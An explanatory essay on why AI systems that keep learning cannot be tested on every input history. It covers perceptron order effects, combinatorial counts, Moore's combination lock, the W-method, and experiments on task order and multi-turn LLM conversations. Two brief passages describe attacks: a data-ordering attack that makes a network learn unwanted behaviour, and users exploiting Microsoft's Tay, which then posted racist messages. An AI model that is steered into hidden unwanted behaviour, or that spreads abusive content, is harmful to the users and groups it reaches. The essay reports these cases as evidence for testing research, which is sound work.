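# Why systems that keep learning cannot be tested on every input sequence, and what can be done instead

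## What it means to test a system that keeps learning

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a learning procedure sets from data. Developers often run that procedure once, before release, and then fix the parameters. In online learning, the model keeps adjusting its parameters during use, in response to the inputs and feedback it receives. For example, a mail filter may change slightly whenever its owner marks a message as spam. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, discusses flight controllers that would also learn during use. After an aileron fails, such a controller would have to learn in flight how to steer with the surfaces that still work.

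Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, note that safety requirements are based on the general idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. This is harder with an online learner, because its answer to a given input may change between the test and the flight.

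### Two functions

Let *s* stand for the learned state: everything the system carries from past inputs that can affect later outputs, such as weights (the parameters of a neural network) or stored memory. Let *x* stand for the input at one step. Two functions describe what happens at that step:

y = f(s, x)

s′ = U(s, x)

The output function f turns the current learned state s and the input x into an output y. The update rule U turns the same pair into the next learned state s′. If the learner also receives feedback, such as a label with the right answer, x includes the feedback, but f does not depend on it because it arrives after the output.

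The system starts in state s₀ and receives inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₖ. Each input updates the state to sᵢ = U(sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), so the next output, f(sₖ, xₖ₊₁), can depend on every earlier input and on their order. The system's history is the ordered sequence of inputs and feedback since it last started afresh.

In a frozen model the update rule changes nothing, so U(s, x) = s for every x. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, describe such a network in an experimental NASA flight control system. Its weights are fixed, so its output depends only on the present inputs, and testers can work out the expected output in advance, within an acceptable error.

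Plenty of conventional software has a memory. A lift controller remembers which floors people have requested, so its U changes s. But a designer chose the possible states, knows what each one means, and can say what the lift should do in each. In an online learner, s contains the parameters that control how f treats every later input, and the incoming data determines their values.

The lift and the learner both have an update rule that changes s, so the two functions alone do not sharply distinguish them. They differ in what people know about their states. Wilkinson and colleagues write that a tester struggles to establish the expected output of an adaptive system because its exact state has evolved through learning and is unobservable. "Unobservable" seems too strong for software whose weights an engineer can print out, but the engineer has no specification of what a system with those particular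 weights should do.

Some systems change their behaviour without learning anything. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of an onboard process that looks up its settings in a table according to airspeed and temperature. It behaves differently at different speeds, but engineers worked out every entry in the table beforehand. In the notation above, airspeed and temperature are part of x, and s does not change. Conversely, a system can have a learned state even if it contains a model whose parameters are frozen. If the system stores notes about past users, its outputs still depend on its history.

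### The same examples in two orders

The perceptron, one of the simplest learning algorithms, is small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose it has two inputs, starts with weights (0, 0), and answers "yes" when the sum is positive and "no" otherwise. If it answers "no" to an example labelled "yes", it adds each of that example's inputs to the matching weight, and if it answers correctly, it leaves the weights unchanged.

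Now take two examples, (2, 1) and (1, 2), both labelled "yes", and give them to two identical copies in opposite orders.

| Step | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | weights (0, 0) | weights (0, 0) |
| First example | (2, 1): sum 0, wrong; weights become (2, 1) | (1, 2): sum 0, wrong; weights become (1, 2) |
| Second example | (1, 2): sum 4, right; no change | (2, 1): sum 4, right; no change |
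| Query (1, −1) | 2 − 1 = 1, "yes" | 1 − 2 = −1, "no" |

Both copies have received the same data with the same labels, and both now answer correctly on everything they were taught, yet they give opposite answers to the query. This happens because the rule updates the weights only after a mistake. The first example causes an update, after which the copy already answers the second correctly, so its weights don't change again. This case, with only two weights and two examples, shows that order can matter. Experiments are needed to find out how often it matters in systems of realistic size.

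### Test cases, oracles, coverage and resets

For a frozen model, a test case is an input with some standard for the output. For an online learner, the input alone does not determine the output, so a test case must specify a history followed by a query. A team's test suite is the set of cases it runs. Exhaustive sequence testing would mean running every possible history up to a stated length and checking the outputs.

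Checking an output requires a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether the output is correct. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), the labels are the oracle. The training data doesn't show which copy is right on (1, −1), so a tester who has only those two labels cannot mark either copy wrong. Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues point out in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs* that teams sometimes use machine learning where nobody knows the expected results in advance, which leaves them without an oracle from the start.

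A coverage measure gives the share of some set of items that a test suite has exercised. The items may be branches in the code, combinations of inputs, or orderings, and the choice matters. For example, copy A's run takes every branch of the little program above, since it includes a "yes" and a "no", an update and a non-update. A tool that counts branches would report full coverage, even though the tester would never have seen copy B's answer.

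A reset is an operation that returns the system from any state to its initial state. In *Conformance Testing*, a survey of methods for testing finite-state systems, Lee and Yannakakis call a reset reliable only if it is sure to work in the actual machine under test as well as in its design. Resetting the perceptron means setting two weights to zero. Larger learners keep state in more places, such as a store of past examples or the training procedure's running averages. If a reset misses one of these, some of the old history carries over into the new test.

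Resets can also make testing more expensive and less effective, so testers often try to use few of them, as Hierons notes in *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine*. The starting conditions chosen in the laboratory may also differ from those in service. Jacklin and colleagues observe that a learning flight controller will sometimes have to restart in mid-air, after a reboot or when a pilot switches it on, so engineers cannot count on the same initial conditions each time.

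### A test can change the thing tested

Suppose a tester gives copy B the query (1, −1) and then supplies the correct label, "yes", as the system's normal operation requires. Copy B has answered "no", so its rule adds (1, −1) to its weights, (1, 2), which become (2, 1). It is now identical to copy A. The test revealed the fault but also removed it, so if the tester repeats the query to confirm the result, she gets "yes".

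Once the system has learned from a test input, the next test examines a different learned state, with a longer history than the tester meant to study. For each history, the tester therefore needs to start with a fresh copy of the system reset to its initial state, replay the history, submit the query, and then discard or restore the copy.

A tester can use two shortcuts. She can sometimes switch learning off and run as many queries as she likes on a frozen copy, which tells her about one learned state in detail. She can also save the state partway through a history and branch from there, so that she runs the shared beginning of several histories only once. With either shortcut, a result about one learned state is still not a result about another. When the learner is coupled to a physical machine, the tester cannot always save and restore the whole state, because rolling back the software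 does not undo wear on an actuator or replace burnt fuel.

### Chance and history

People often call systems like these unpredictable, which can mean either that they involve chance or that predicting them requires knowing what they have learned from. The perceptron involves no chance. If copy A starts from (0, 0) and gets its two examples in the same order, it will end at (2, 1) every time. Jacklin and colleagues make the same point about flight software, saying that an adaptive program behaves deterministically if it starts from the same initial conditions and gets the same inputs. Wilkinson and colleagues say that a user can predict an adaptive system's performance only by knowing its learning history.

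Real learners may also involve chance. Some sometimes pick an untried action to explore, and multithreaded programs can give different results depending on which thread reaches the shared data first. Testers handle this by repeating tests. The program that Demougeot and colleagues tested had a 10 per cent probability of exploring alternatives, so they ran each test sequence 100 times to smooth out the effect. If the randomness comes from a software generator, a tester can also fix its seed, which makes the generator part of the initial state.

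Repeating a test does not show how a system with a different history would answer. Running copy A's history a hundred times gives a very good estimate of how copy A answers, but no information about copy B. A tester who attributes a surprising output to chance may miss that some other order of events produces it every time.

### Testing a model and testing the program that learns

Copies A and B are two models, and one learning program made both of them. Testing either copy means putting queries to it and judging the answers. Testing the program means asking whether it builds good models from the whole range of data it might meet. Demougeot and colleagues write this second question as a condition:

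for every D in Scope, P₁(D) implies P₂(M_D)

Here D is a sequence of training data, Scope is the set of all such sequences the program might encounter, and M_D is the model that the program builds from D. P₁ is a property of the data, and P₂ is a property that the model should have when the data has P₁. Their example is a robot that learns its way around a building from example routes. If none of the routes uses a certain corridor (P₁), then the robot should get from A to B without passing through that corridor (P₂). One sequence that satisfies P₁ but yields a model without P₂ is enough to show a fault.

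The perceptron fits this scheme. Let P₁ be "D contains (2, 1) and (1, 2), once each, both labelled yes". If P₂ is "the model outputs yes for both examples", the program passes whichever example comes first. If P₂ is "the model outputs yes for (1, −1)", the program passes in one order and fails in the other, even though every line of its code does what the programmer intended. A tester who examined only copy A would have been right to approve that model, but would not have discovered the program's failure.

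Some standard tools for testing a trained model do not work for testing a learning program. One is cross-validation, in which developers hold back part of the training data and use it to score the model. Demougeot and colleagues reject it for online learners because it does not capture the link between a particular sequence of data and the resulting model. A test of a learning program has to build and then evaluate a model for each sequence of interest, so they write their tests as scenarios of learning and evaluation steps. A deployed online learner needs this kind of testing even if its developers care only about the one copy they ship, because that copy will keep changing into new models.

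### The argument in four premises

The case against exhaustive sequence testing can now take a compact form.

1. The output of an online learner on a given input depends on its history, including the order of that history.
2. The possible histories are too many to run, because their number multiplies with each further input.
3. Nobody knows a small set of histories whose results stand for all the rest.
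4. Time for testing is limited.

Any test programme a team can finish will therefore leave out some input histories, and the learner may behave differently on those even if it passes every test.

An obvious objection is that the second and fourth premises have counterparts for software that never learns. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Exhaustive testing is therefore impractical even though the multiplier keeps no history. Dijkstra proposed using the circuit's structure to reason about all the products together, since a tester who treats it as a black box can only sample them.

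Only the first and third premises are therefore specific to systems that learn. The first has wide support among people who test such systems professionally. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the US Department of Defense, Tate, Grier and colleagues conclude that a traditional comprehensive approach to testing is impractical or impossible for systems whose response to a given input can change over time.

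The third premise is more open to dispute, because it is false for some systems with memory. Lee and Yannakakis consider a machine with n states, p possible inputs and a reliable reset. A test of length on the order of pn³ will expose every faulty version that has no more than n states, so a finite test can establish correct behaviour on infinitely many input sequences. The result also assumes that the machine does not change during the test. An online learner can meet that assumption if the tester counts its weights as part of the state, since f and U stay fixed, but n must then include every possible setting of the weights. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that real-valued parameters have infinitely many possible values even within a restricted range. On a digital computer the number is finite, but still too large for anyone to run a test whose length grows with its cube. The method also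 needs a correct reference machine to compare against, and for most learned states no one has specified what correct behaviour would be.

Testers of ordinary software reduce the number of tests they need by using equivalence classes, groups of inputs that a program treats alike, so that one test can represent the group. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a similar technique for learned states, and a way to measure how much of the space of such states a test suite had covered. In 2016 they reported that no such techniques were known. This does not rule out a proof that, for a particular learner with a suitable update rule, a few histories can represent the rest.

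## How the number of possible histories grows

The case against exhaustive sequence testing depends on there being too many possible histories to run. A team can check this by counting sequences if it does not know which inputs will arrive, or orderings if it knows which inputs will arrive but not when.

### Sequences and orderings

Suppose a system can receive k kinds of input and any kind can arrive at any step. It then has k possible histories of one step. Each can continue in k ways, so there are k² histories of two steps and kⁿ of n steps. If the system also receives feedback, each combination of input and feedback counts as a separate kind. For example, if a mail filter distinguishes five types of message and its owner can either mark each message as spam or leave it alone, the filter has ten kinds of input.

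If a system can receive any of ten kinds of input at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. A computer that runs a million histories a second would need about 3.2 million years to run them all.

Suppose the team knows the inputs but not their order. For example, 20 hospitals will each send one batch of records to a shared model, and the batches could arrive in any order. Any of the 20 can be first, any of the remaining 19 can be next, and so on, so n distinct inputs have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings. For 20 inputs, that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, which the same computer would need about 77,000 years to test.

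Perceptron copies A and B received the same two examples in opposite orders, the only two orders possible. If either example could have arrived at either step, there would have been four sequences, because a copy could also have received (2, 1) twice or (1, 2) twice. As inputs and steps are added, the number of sequences grows much faster than the number of orderings. Twenty kinds of input over 20 steps give about 10²⁶ sequences, and only one in 43 million of them uses every kind exactly once.

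Repeated inputs reduce the number of orderings, since swapping two identical inputs changes nothing. Twenty inputs made up of ten kinds that each arrive twice have about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ orderings, which the computer could run in 75 years. The figure of 77,000 years applies only when all 20 inputs differ. As distinct inputs are added, the number of orderings eventually grows faster than the number of sequences. Each further step multiplies the number of sequences by the same k, whereas the 21st distinct input multiplies the number of orderings by 21 and the 22nd by 22. There are more orderings of 25 distinct inputs than there are sequences of 25 steps with ten kinds of input.

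Both running times are optimistic. They assume only ten kinds of input, but a controller that reads two 16-bit sensors has about 4.3 billion, and testing all its two-step histories at the same rate would take about 580,000 years. That rate, a million histories a second, is also fast, since each history involves 20 updates, a query and a reset.

Branching from saved states reduces the work, but not by enough. Running every 20-step sequence from the start takes 2 × 10²¹ updates. Branching at every step reduces this 18-fold, to about 1.1 × 10²⁰, which would still take about 180,000 years.

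### Why faster computers add only a few steps

With ten kinds of input, each further step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer that is ten times faster can test histories one step longer in the same time. With k kinds of input, a computer F times faster adds log F / log k steps. The table gives the longest histories that a team could test exhaustively in one year.

| Histories per second | Steps, with ten kinds of input | Distinct inputs, in every order |
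|---|---|---|
| A million | 13 | 16 |
| A billion | 16 | 18 |
| A trillion | 19 | 20 |

If a team replaces one computer with a million, it can test histories that are six steps longer, or all the orderings of a set with four more inputs. A mail filter could receive that many additional messages in an hour.

### Counting states instead of histories

These figures may overstate the number of tests needed, because the output function f and the update rule U depend on the past only through the learned state s. If two histories lead to the same s, the system will behave identically after either of them, so a tester needs to examine only one. The relevant count would then be the number of distinct states.

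Testing each state of a system instead of each input sequence can require far fewer checks. Suppose a simplified lift serves ten floors, remembers which ones people have requested, and never clears a request. Twenty requests can arrive in 10²⁰ different sequences, but they can produce only 1,023 different sets of requested floors. If a tester knows that nothing else affects the lift's behaviour, they can try each of the ten possible next requests in each of those states. That requires 10,230 checks, which would take about a hundredth of a second at a million checks per second.

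The objection is correct, and some designers build learners in which many histories lead to the same state. But this reduces testing enough to matter only if the number of states is small. A learner with just ten weights, each stored in 8 bits, has up to 2⁸⁰ learned states, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. That is 12,000 times the number of 20-step histories in the first example, and a tester who checked a million states a second would need 38 billion years. With ten kinds of input, the possible histories do not outnumber the possible states until the 25th step, so before then there are enough states for every history to lead to a different one.

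The limit of 2⁸⁰ is an upper one, because an update rule may never produce most of the possible settings. To rely on a lower number, the tester has to derive it from the rule. She also has to include everything else the system remembers. If the training procedure keeps a running average for each weight at the same precision, the limit rises to 2¹⁶⁰. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) points out that even one additional true-or-false variable can double the number of states.

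### Moore's combination lock

A machine with few states can still require an enormous number of tests if the tester has to treat it as a black box, sending inputs and observing outputs without looking inside. The standard example is the combination-lock machine, which Edward Moore introduced in a 1956 paper of thought experiments about machines with internal states.

The lock's states form a row. In each state, one input moves the machine to the next state, and any other input sends it back to the start. Every state except the last produces the same output. Suppose this output is correct, but in the last state the machine does something dangerous. A tester who does not know the combination cannot tell when she is close to it, because a sequence with 19 correct inputs produces the same outputs as one with none.

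Yannakakis says in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* that the tester of a lock with d inputs and n states must try all dⁿ⁻¹ combinations. A lock with ten inputs and 21 states therefore has 10²⁰ combinations, the same number as the 20-step histories above. Storing which of the 21 states the lock is in takes only five bits of memory, less than a single weight in the ten-weight learner. So even a tester who has shown that a black box has only 21 states may face 3.2 million years of testing.

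The lock is hard to test because the tester can't see any progress. If the lock clicked after each correct input, the tester could find the combination one position at a time, in at most 200 tries. Yannakakis lists machines in which every state has its own output as an easy case. The tester then only needs to try every input in every state, which would take 210 checks for this lock.

A lock is a worst case. It proves that a black-box test suite that omits some combinations cannot guarantee the absence of a fault, but it does not show whether faults in ordinary learners are as hard to find, or how likely a tester is to find easier ones by sampling histories.

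If the number of states has no limit, no finite test suite, however large, can guarantee that a machine is correct. Vaandrager and Melse give a short proof. Let N be the number of inputs in the longest test of a finite suite. Some machine behaves correctly for the first N inputs and incorrectly afterwards, and it passes every test. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* similarly notes that no algorithm can work out the structure of every machine whose number of states is unknown.

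### The W-method

A finite test can give a guarantee if the number of states is limited, as Lee and Yannakakis's result shows. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently found what is now called the W-method, a way to construct test suites that give this guarantee. It starts from a specification, a machine that describes the correct behaviour, and generates tests for an implementation that may have faults. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) call such a suite complete in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*.

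Each test has three parts:

- an access sequence, which takes the specification to one of its states;
- a middle part, which runs through every possible sequence of inputs up to a certain length;
- a separating sequence, which produces different outputs from different states and so reveals where the machine has ended up.

*Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines* (Soucha, 2019) uses the example of a turnstile, which is small enough to show how the method works. The turnstile accepts two inputs, a coin and a push. It starts locked, and a coin unlocks it. Further coins have no effect, and a push then lets one person through and locks it again. The specification therefore has two states, locked and unlocked. A single push tells them apart, because the bar moves only when the turnstile is unlocked.

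If the implementation has at most two states, the W-method needs three tests, once the tester drops any that form the beginning of a longer one. The tests are "push, push", "coin, push, push" and "coin, coin, push". One of Soucha's faulty turnstiles locks the bar again after a second coin, so it fails the last test.

Another of Soucha's turnstiles has a third state, and lets two people through if someone inserts two coins. It passes all three tests because none of them contains two coins followed by two pushes. A tester who allows for one extra state gets a suite of six tests, which includes that sequence and exposes the fault. Each additional state doubles the suite, because the middle part must include all sequences one input longer. With ten extra states the suite has 3,072 tests, and with 30 it has 3.2 billion.

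For the general bound, let k again be the number of kinds of input, but let n now be the number of states in the specification and m the largest number that the implementation might have. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives the worst-case total length of a suite as being on the order of

k^(m − n + 1) × n³

When m equals n, this reduces to the cubic bound that Lee and Yannakakis gave for machines without extra states. The table shows the formula's values for a specification with 20 states and ten kinds of input, ignoring constant factors.

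| Extra states (m − n) | Inputs in the suite | Time at a million inputs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10⁴ | 0.08 seconds |
| 5 | 8 × 10⁹ | 2.2 hours |
| 10 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 25 years |
| 20 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 250 billion years |

The amount of testing required grows only with the cube of the number of specified states, n, but it grows exponentially with the number of extra states. If the tester overlooks one true-or-false variable, 20 states could become 40, which would move her from the first row of the table to the last. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of uncertainty about the black box, and the resulting exponential growth as unavoidable.

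The method is practical when there are few extra states. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow (1978) applied it by hand to designs for three systems, assuming no extra states in each. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 test sequences, averaging four inputs each, which revealed eight errors. A process-control module with five states needed 48 sequences, which revealed a subtle error that standard coverage tests could have missed.

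Chow also wrote that the method has a limit, because a finite-state machine cannot adequately model a control structure that depends on variables with a large range of values. A learner's weights are such variables. Its specification may still be small. For example, "never deflect the rudder by more than ten degrees" needs only one state, so all the learner's other states count as extra. Once m − n reaches 19, the middle part of the tests includes every sequence of 20 inputs, so the W-method saves nothing over exhaustive testing for histories of that length.

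### Weaker assumptions and smaller suites

Later researchers have tried to reduce the exponential number of tests by assuming more about the machine. In *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) consider a coffee machine whose four inputs are a coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. The W-method produces 112 tests when it allows for two extra states. If the tester assumes that the tea and espresso buttons are not needed to reach any new state, she can leave them out of the middle part of each test and run only 12 tests. Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check such an assumption on a black box, so they use their smaller suites mainly to find faults sooner.

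Vaandrager and Melse limit how far away the implementation's states can be, rather than how many there are. They assume that a tester can reach every state by one of a chosen set of sequences, followed by at most a few arbitrary inputs. This assumption allows far more extra states, and they prove that the W-method's test suites remain complete under it.

The assumption seems reasonable for controllers with a fixed set of states. It suits online learners less well, because a learner may enter a new state at each step for as long as it is in service. If a state lies 1,000 inputs beyond every sequence the tester has chosen, the "few arbitrary inputs" become 1,000, and there are k¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose them.

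### What access to the code changes

The W-method assumes a black box, a reliable reset and a known limit on the number of states. Its original form also covers only machines that involve no chance. Kocsis and colleagues have extended it to some machines in which the same input can lead to several next states.

The reset matters less than the state limit. Yannakakis reports a randomised algorithm that very probably constructs a suitable test for a machine without a reset, with a length on the order of dn⁴ log n, compared with dn³ for a machine with one. For 20 states, the lack of a reset multiplies the length by less than 100, whereas five unexpected extra states multiply it by 100,000 if there are ten kinds of input.

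A developer with access to the code is no longer testing a black box. She can read the combination of Moore's lock in the program, and would probably notice that it was there. She can also print the state after every input, so she doesn't need separating sequences to infer it. As in Yannakakis's easy case, where every state is visible, she only has to try each input in each state. This avoids the exponential number of trials that hidden states require, so the lock takes 210 checks instead of 10²⁰ trials. The learner with ten 8-bit weights and ten kinds of input still takes up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ checks, because reading the states does not reduce their number.

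For that, the developer has to reason about the update rule, as Dijkstra reasoned about his multiplier, and show that a property holds for large groups of states at once. In model checking, an established technique, a program checks whether a model of the system has a required property. Yannakakis contrasts this with black-box checking, which works for someone who knows the required property but has no model. A learning algorithm builds a model from test results, a model checker examines it, and a conformance test then compares it with the real system. The conformance test again depends on a limit on the number of states. A regulator or customer without the code is therefore in a much weaker position than the developer, even if both can run the same tests.

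### The state-space problem in defence planning

The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) lists "State-Space Explosion" as the first challenge in testing autonomous systems. According to the document, such systems are typically adaptive and may learn, and nobody can exhaustively search or test their decision space, which grows exponentially with the conditions and interactions involved. It cites a 2010 Air Force study, *Technology Horizons*, according to which a lack of suitable verification methods kept all but relatively low levels of autonomy out of use. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Werner Dahm, the Air Force's chief scientist, told a conference that verification of "highly adaptable, highly autonomous systems" did not yet exist and was the highest priority for extra research money.

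These statements show that large buyers took the problem seriously, but they include no counts, and the strategy is imprecise about the cause. Testing all possible states and all ranges of inputs was already impossible for Dijkstra's multiplier, but the strategy describes it as standard practice that autonomy has made unachievable. The strategy also treats unpredictable outputs and an excessive number of cases as one challenge, although a deterministic learner can still have far too many histories to test.

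The working group comes closer to the specific difficulty of learning systems when it discusses unpredictable environments. It notes that autonomous decisions are "not necessarily memoryless", so testers have to consider how situations combine over time as well as the current situation. For a system with ten kinds of input, there are ten cases if testers consider only the current input, and 10²⁰ if they consider the last 20 inputs.

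## How much the order of inputs changes real systems

In the perceptron example, changing the order of the inputs reversed an answer. If order changed the outputs of real systems only rarely and slightly, a tester could run a few input histories and reasonably ignore the rest, however many there were.

To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter has to keep the inputs and the starting state the same, change only the sequence, and repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance. Many well-known experiments on the effects of past inputs vary something other than order, so they are weaker evidence about order. They do show that past inputs matter, which is part of the first premise.

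### Where systems keep their history

An online learner keeps its history in its weights. This is the only case that counts as online learning in the strict sense.

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its weights are usually frozen during use, but each time the user sends a message, it receives the whole conversation so far, called its context. The update rule U adds each message and reply to the context, so the conversation is part of the learned state s.

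An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Some agents also save notes that they can read in later sessions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent stateful if it preserves such material, adaptive if it updates the material from experience, and self-evolving if it makes those updates as part of its own operation.

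The counting argument applies in all three cases because each new input changes s. Different sequences of lift requests could lead to the same state, but two different conversations can't until the text grows so long that the system has to cut or summarise it. Resets are easier, however, because opening a new conversation empties the context, although it leaves an agent's stored notes in place.

### The same training data in different orders

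In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker could stop a neural network from learning, or make it learn unwanted behaviour, by changing only the order of its training data. An attacker can look for unusually harmful orders, so this result does not show how ordinary orders affect learning.

Research on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, gives a better idea. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, analyse a linear network, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. When it learns a new task, its weights become

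W′ = W(I − Q) + V

Here I is the identity matrix, Q picks out the directions in the input space that the new task uses, and V is the solution to that task. Training therefore replaces whatever the old weights did in those directions with V. If no two tasks share any directions, nothing is lost and the order makes no difference, but otherwise later tasks overwrite parts of earlier ones.

Li and Hiratani used a linear model to calculate the final error for all 120 orders of five tasks, each of which most resembled its neighbours in a chain. The worst order produced about seven times as much error as the best, though that figure applies only to the linear model. They derived two rules from the model. The first is to begin with the least typical task and end with the most typical one, and the second is to place dissimilar tasks next to each other. They then trained nonlinear networks on pairs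 of image categories, such as cats and ships, from three standard datasets. Orders that followed either rule did better than both orders that did the opposite and the average random order. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks with internal feedback, which performed worse when they learned similar tasks in succession than when they alternated between dissimilar ones.

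In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on a task closer to a safety-critical application, predicting where vehicles would go on four types of road. They trained a model on the road types in all 24 orders with each of four learning algorithms. They repeated each combination three times, making 288 runs, which let them separate the effect of order from chance differences between runs.

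Task order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in both the error on each task just after the model had learned it and the later change in that error. But 90% to 99% of the order effect came from which task was first. The table gives average errors, where the error is the distance in metres from a vehicle's true endpoint to the closest of the model's candidate predictions.

| First task | Error on that task after the first stage | Average error on all four tasks at the end |
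|---|---|---|
| Urban merge | 21.52 | 1.28 |
| Highway merge | 2.77 | 1.52 |
| Intersection | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| Roundabout | 1.32 | 1.48 |

The urban merge had only 5,378 training records, and each of the other tasks had at least nine times as many. A model that started with the urban merge learned it very badly, but recovered when it trained on the other roads. A tester who examined only the finished models would conclude that the starting task hardly mattered, but it would matter a great deal to a company that put its model into service after the first stage.

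When the researchers left out the first stage, order accounted for about a quarter of the variation in error on newly learned tasks, and chance differences between runs for about half. Order therefore had a modest effect in most of this experiment and a very large effect at the first stage. The 21-metre failure occurred on the first task, so it did not depend on a long history. The urban merge had the least data and the most distinctive vehicle speeds, and the researchers say that either or both may have caused the failure. Testing each possible first task would have found the failure in four runs.

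The effect can be smaller still when every part of the training sequence contains a mixture of data. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended a family of small language models to ten training runs at each of five sizes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used some of these runs to track which types of text contributed most at each stage of training. Runs that differed only in data order went through the same broad stages, although order may have caused slightly more variation than the random starting weights did. One run of a 410-million-parameter model behaved quite differently, but it differed from the other runs in both starting weights and data order, so it does not show the effect of order alone.

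The effect was probably near zero because two random shuffles of a large mixed dataset resemble each other far more than two orders of separate tasks do. An online learner in service may not get a well-shuffled sequence. For example, a vehicle might drive on motorways for a month before it reaches a city.

### Models that adapt to the inputs they receive

Experiments on test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to unlabelled inputs as they arrive, come closer to learning in service. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) studied four adaptation methods for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Each method started afresh and received the same images in a random order, from easy to hard, or from hard to easy. The largest difference in accuracy was 1.7 percentage points, on a set of food photographs, and the smallest was 0.03. *Prototype-Based Test-Time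 Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested another method on three random shuffles of each dataset and found that accuracy varied by less than 0.15% on average.

These experiments change only the order of the inputs, and the effects are small. The four CLIP methods store past evidence in a cache or in running statistics, so they are not online learners in the strict sense. Some statistics, such as a simple average, are the same in any order, and some designers choose learners because they have this property.

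Less random sequences can be harder for a system that keeps learning. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) compared four orderings of the same video clips, including one that grouped the clips by class. A frozen model had exactly the same accuracy in all four, because it does not change between inputs. The paper attributes its own method's advantage over other adaptive methods to its stability on structured sequences like the grouped one, which suggests that the others were less stable.

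A stable accuracy score can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model is 85% accurate after each of two histories. The two versions could make their errors on completely different images, and they would then disagree on 30% of all the test images. The first premise is about the answer to a given input, so a tester would need to know how often the two versions disagree as well as how accurate each one is.

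Public accounts of deployed systems seldom allow such comparisons. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Microsoft attributed inappropriate responses to Tay's learning, but Fortune also noted that Tay's design included repeating users' statements. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, users exploited a "repeat after me" function, but Tay also absorbed some of their language and used it without being told to repeat it, for example when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. So not every offensive output was repetition on request, but Tay may not have learned the content of that reply from users after its release, and the public evidence does not settle how much learning contributed.

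### Conversations with language models

In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that reordering the worked examples in a prompt could lower a language model's accuracy from near the best known results to little better than guessing. Later research has mostly studied whole conversations, where the effect of order is harder to isolate.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. They gave each model every instruction in a single message, and also in pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. They ran each combination ten times, simulating more than 200,000 conversations in total.

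One problem Laban and colleagues used involves a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while two melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours. If the melting rate is given last, a model may already have answered "three hours" and have to abandon that answer. Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a solution too early and then relied on it too heavily.

Splitting the instructions reduced scores by an average of 39%. In a control condition that listed all the pieces in one message, scores averaged 95% of those for the original instructions, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models' best results for each instruction fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled.

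This comparison shows that a conversation can change the outcome, but it does not isolate the effect of order, because the single-message condition has no conversation. Another condition comes closer to the first premise, because the simulated user ended the conversation by restating all the information in one message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6 out of 100 after that message, compared with 90.9 when it received the same information as a list with no previous conversation. The final inputs were nearly the same, so most of the difference must come from the earlier conversation.

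Random word choice does not fully explain the variation either. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At the lowest temperature, the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst results on complete instructions fell to 2.8 points. In split conversations it stayed at around 30 points, even when the simulated user was also set to the lowest temperature. Models can still give different replies to the same input at that temperature, and a small early difference can become part of the context for every later reply.

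Newer models lose less performance when instructions are split. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team retested the six tasks on recent models, the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 627 of the split instructions and measured losses on a scale from 0 to 1. It found losses of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o.

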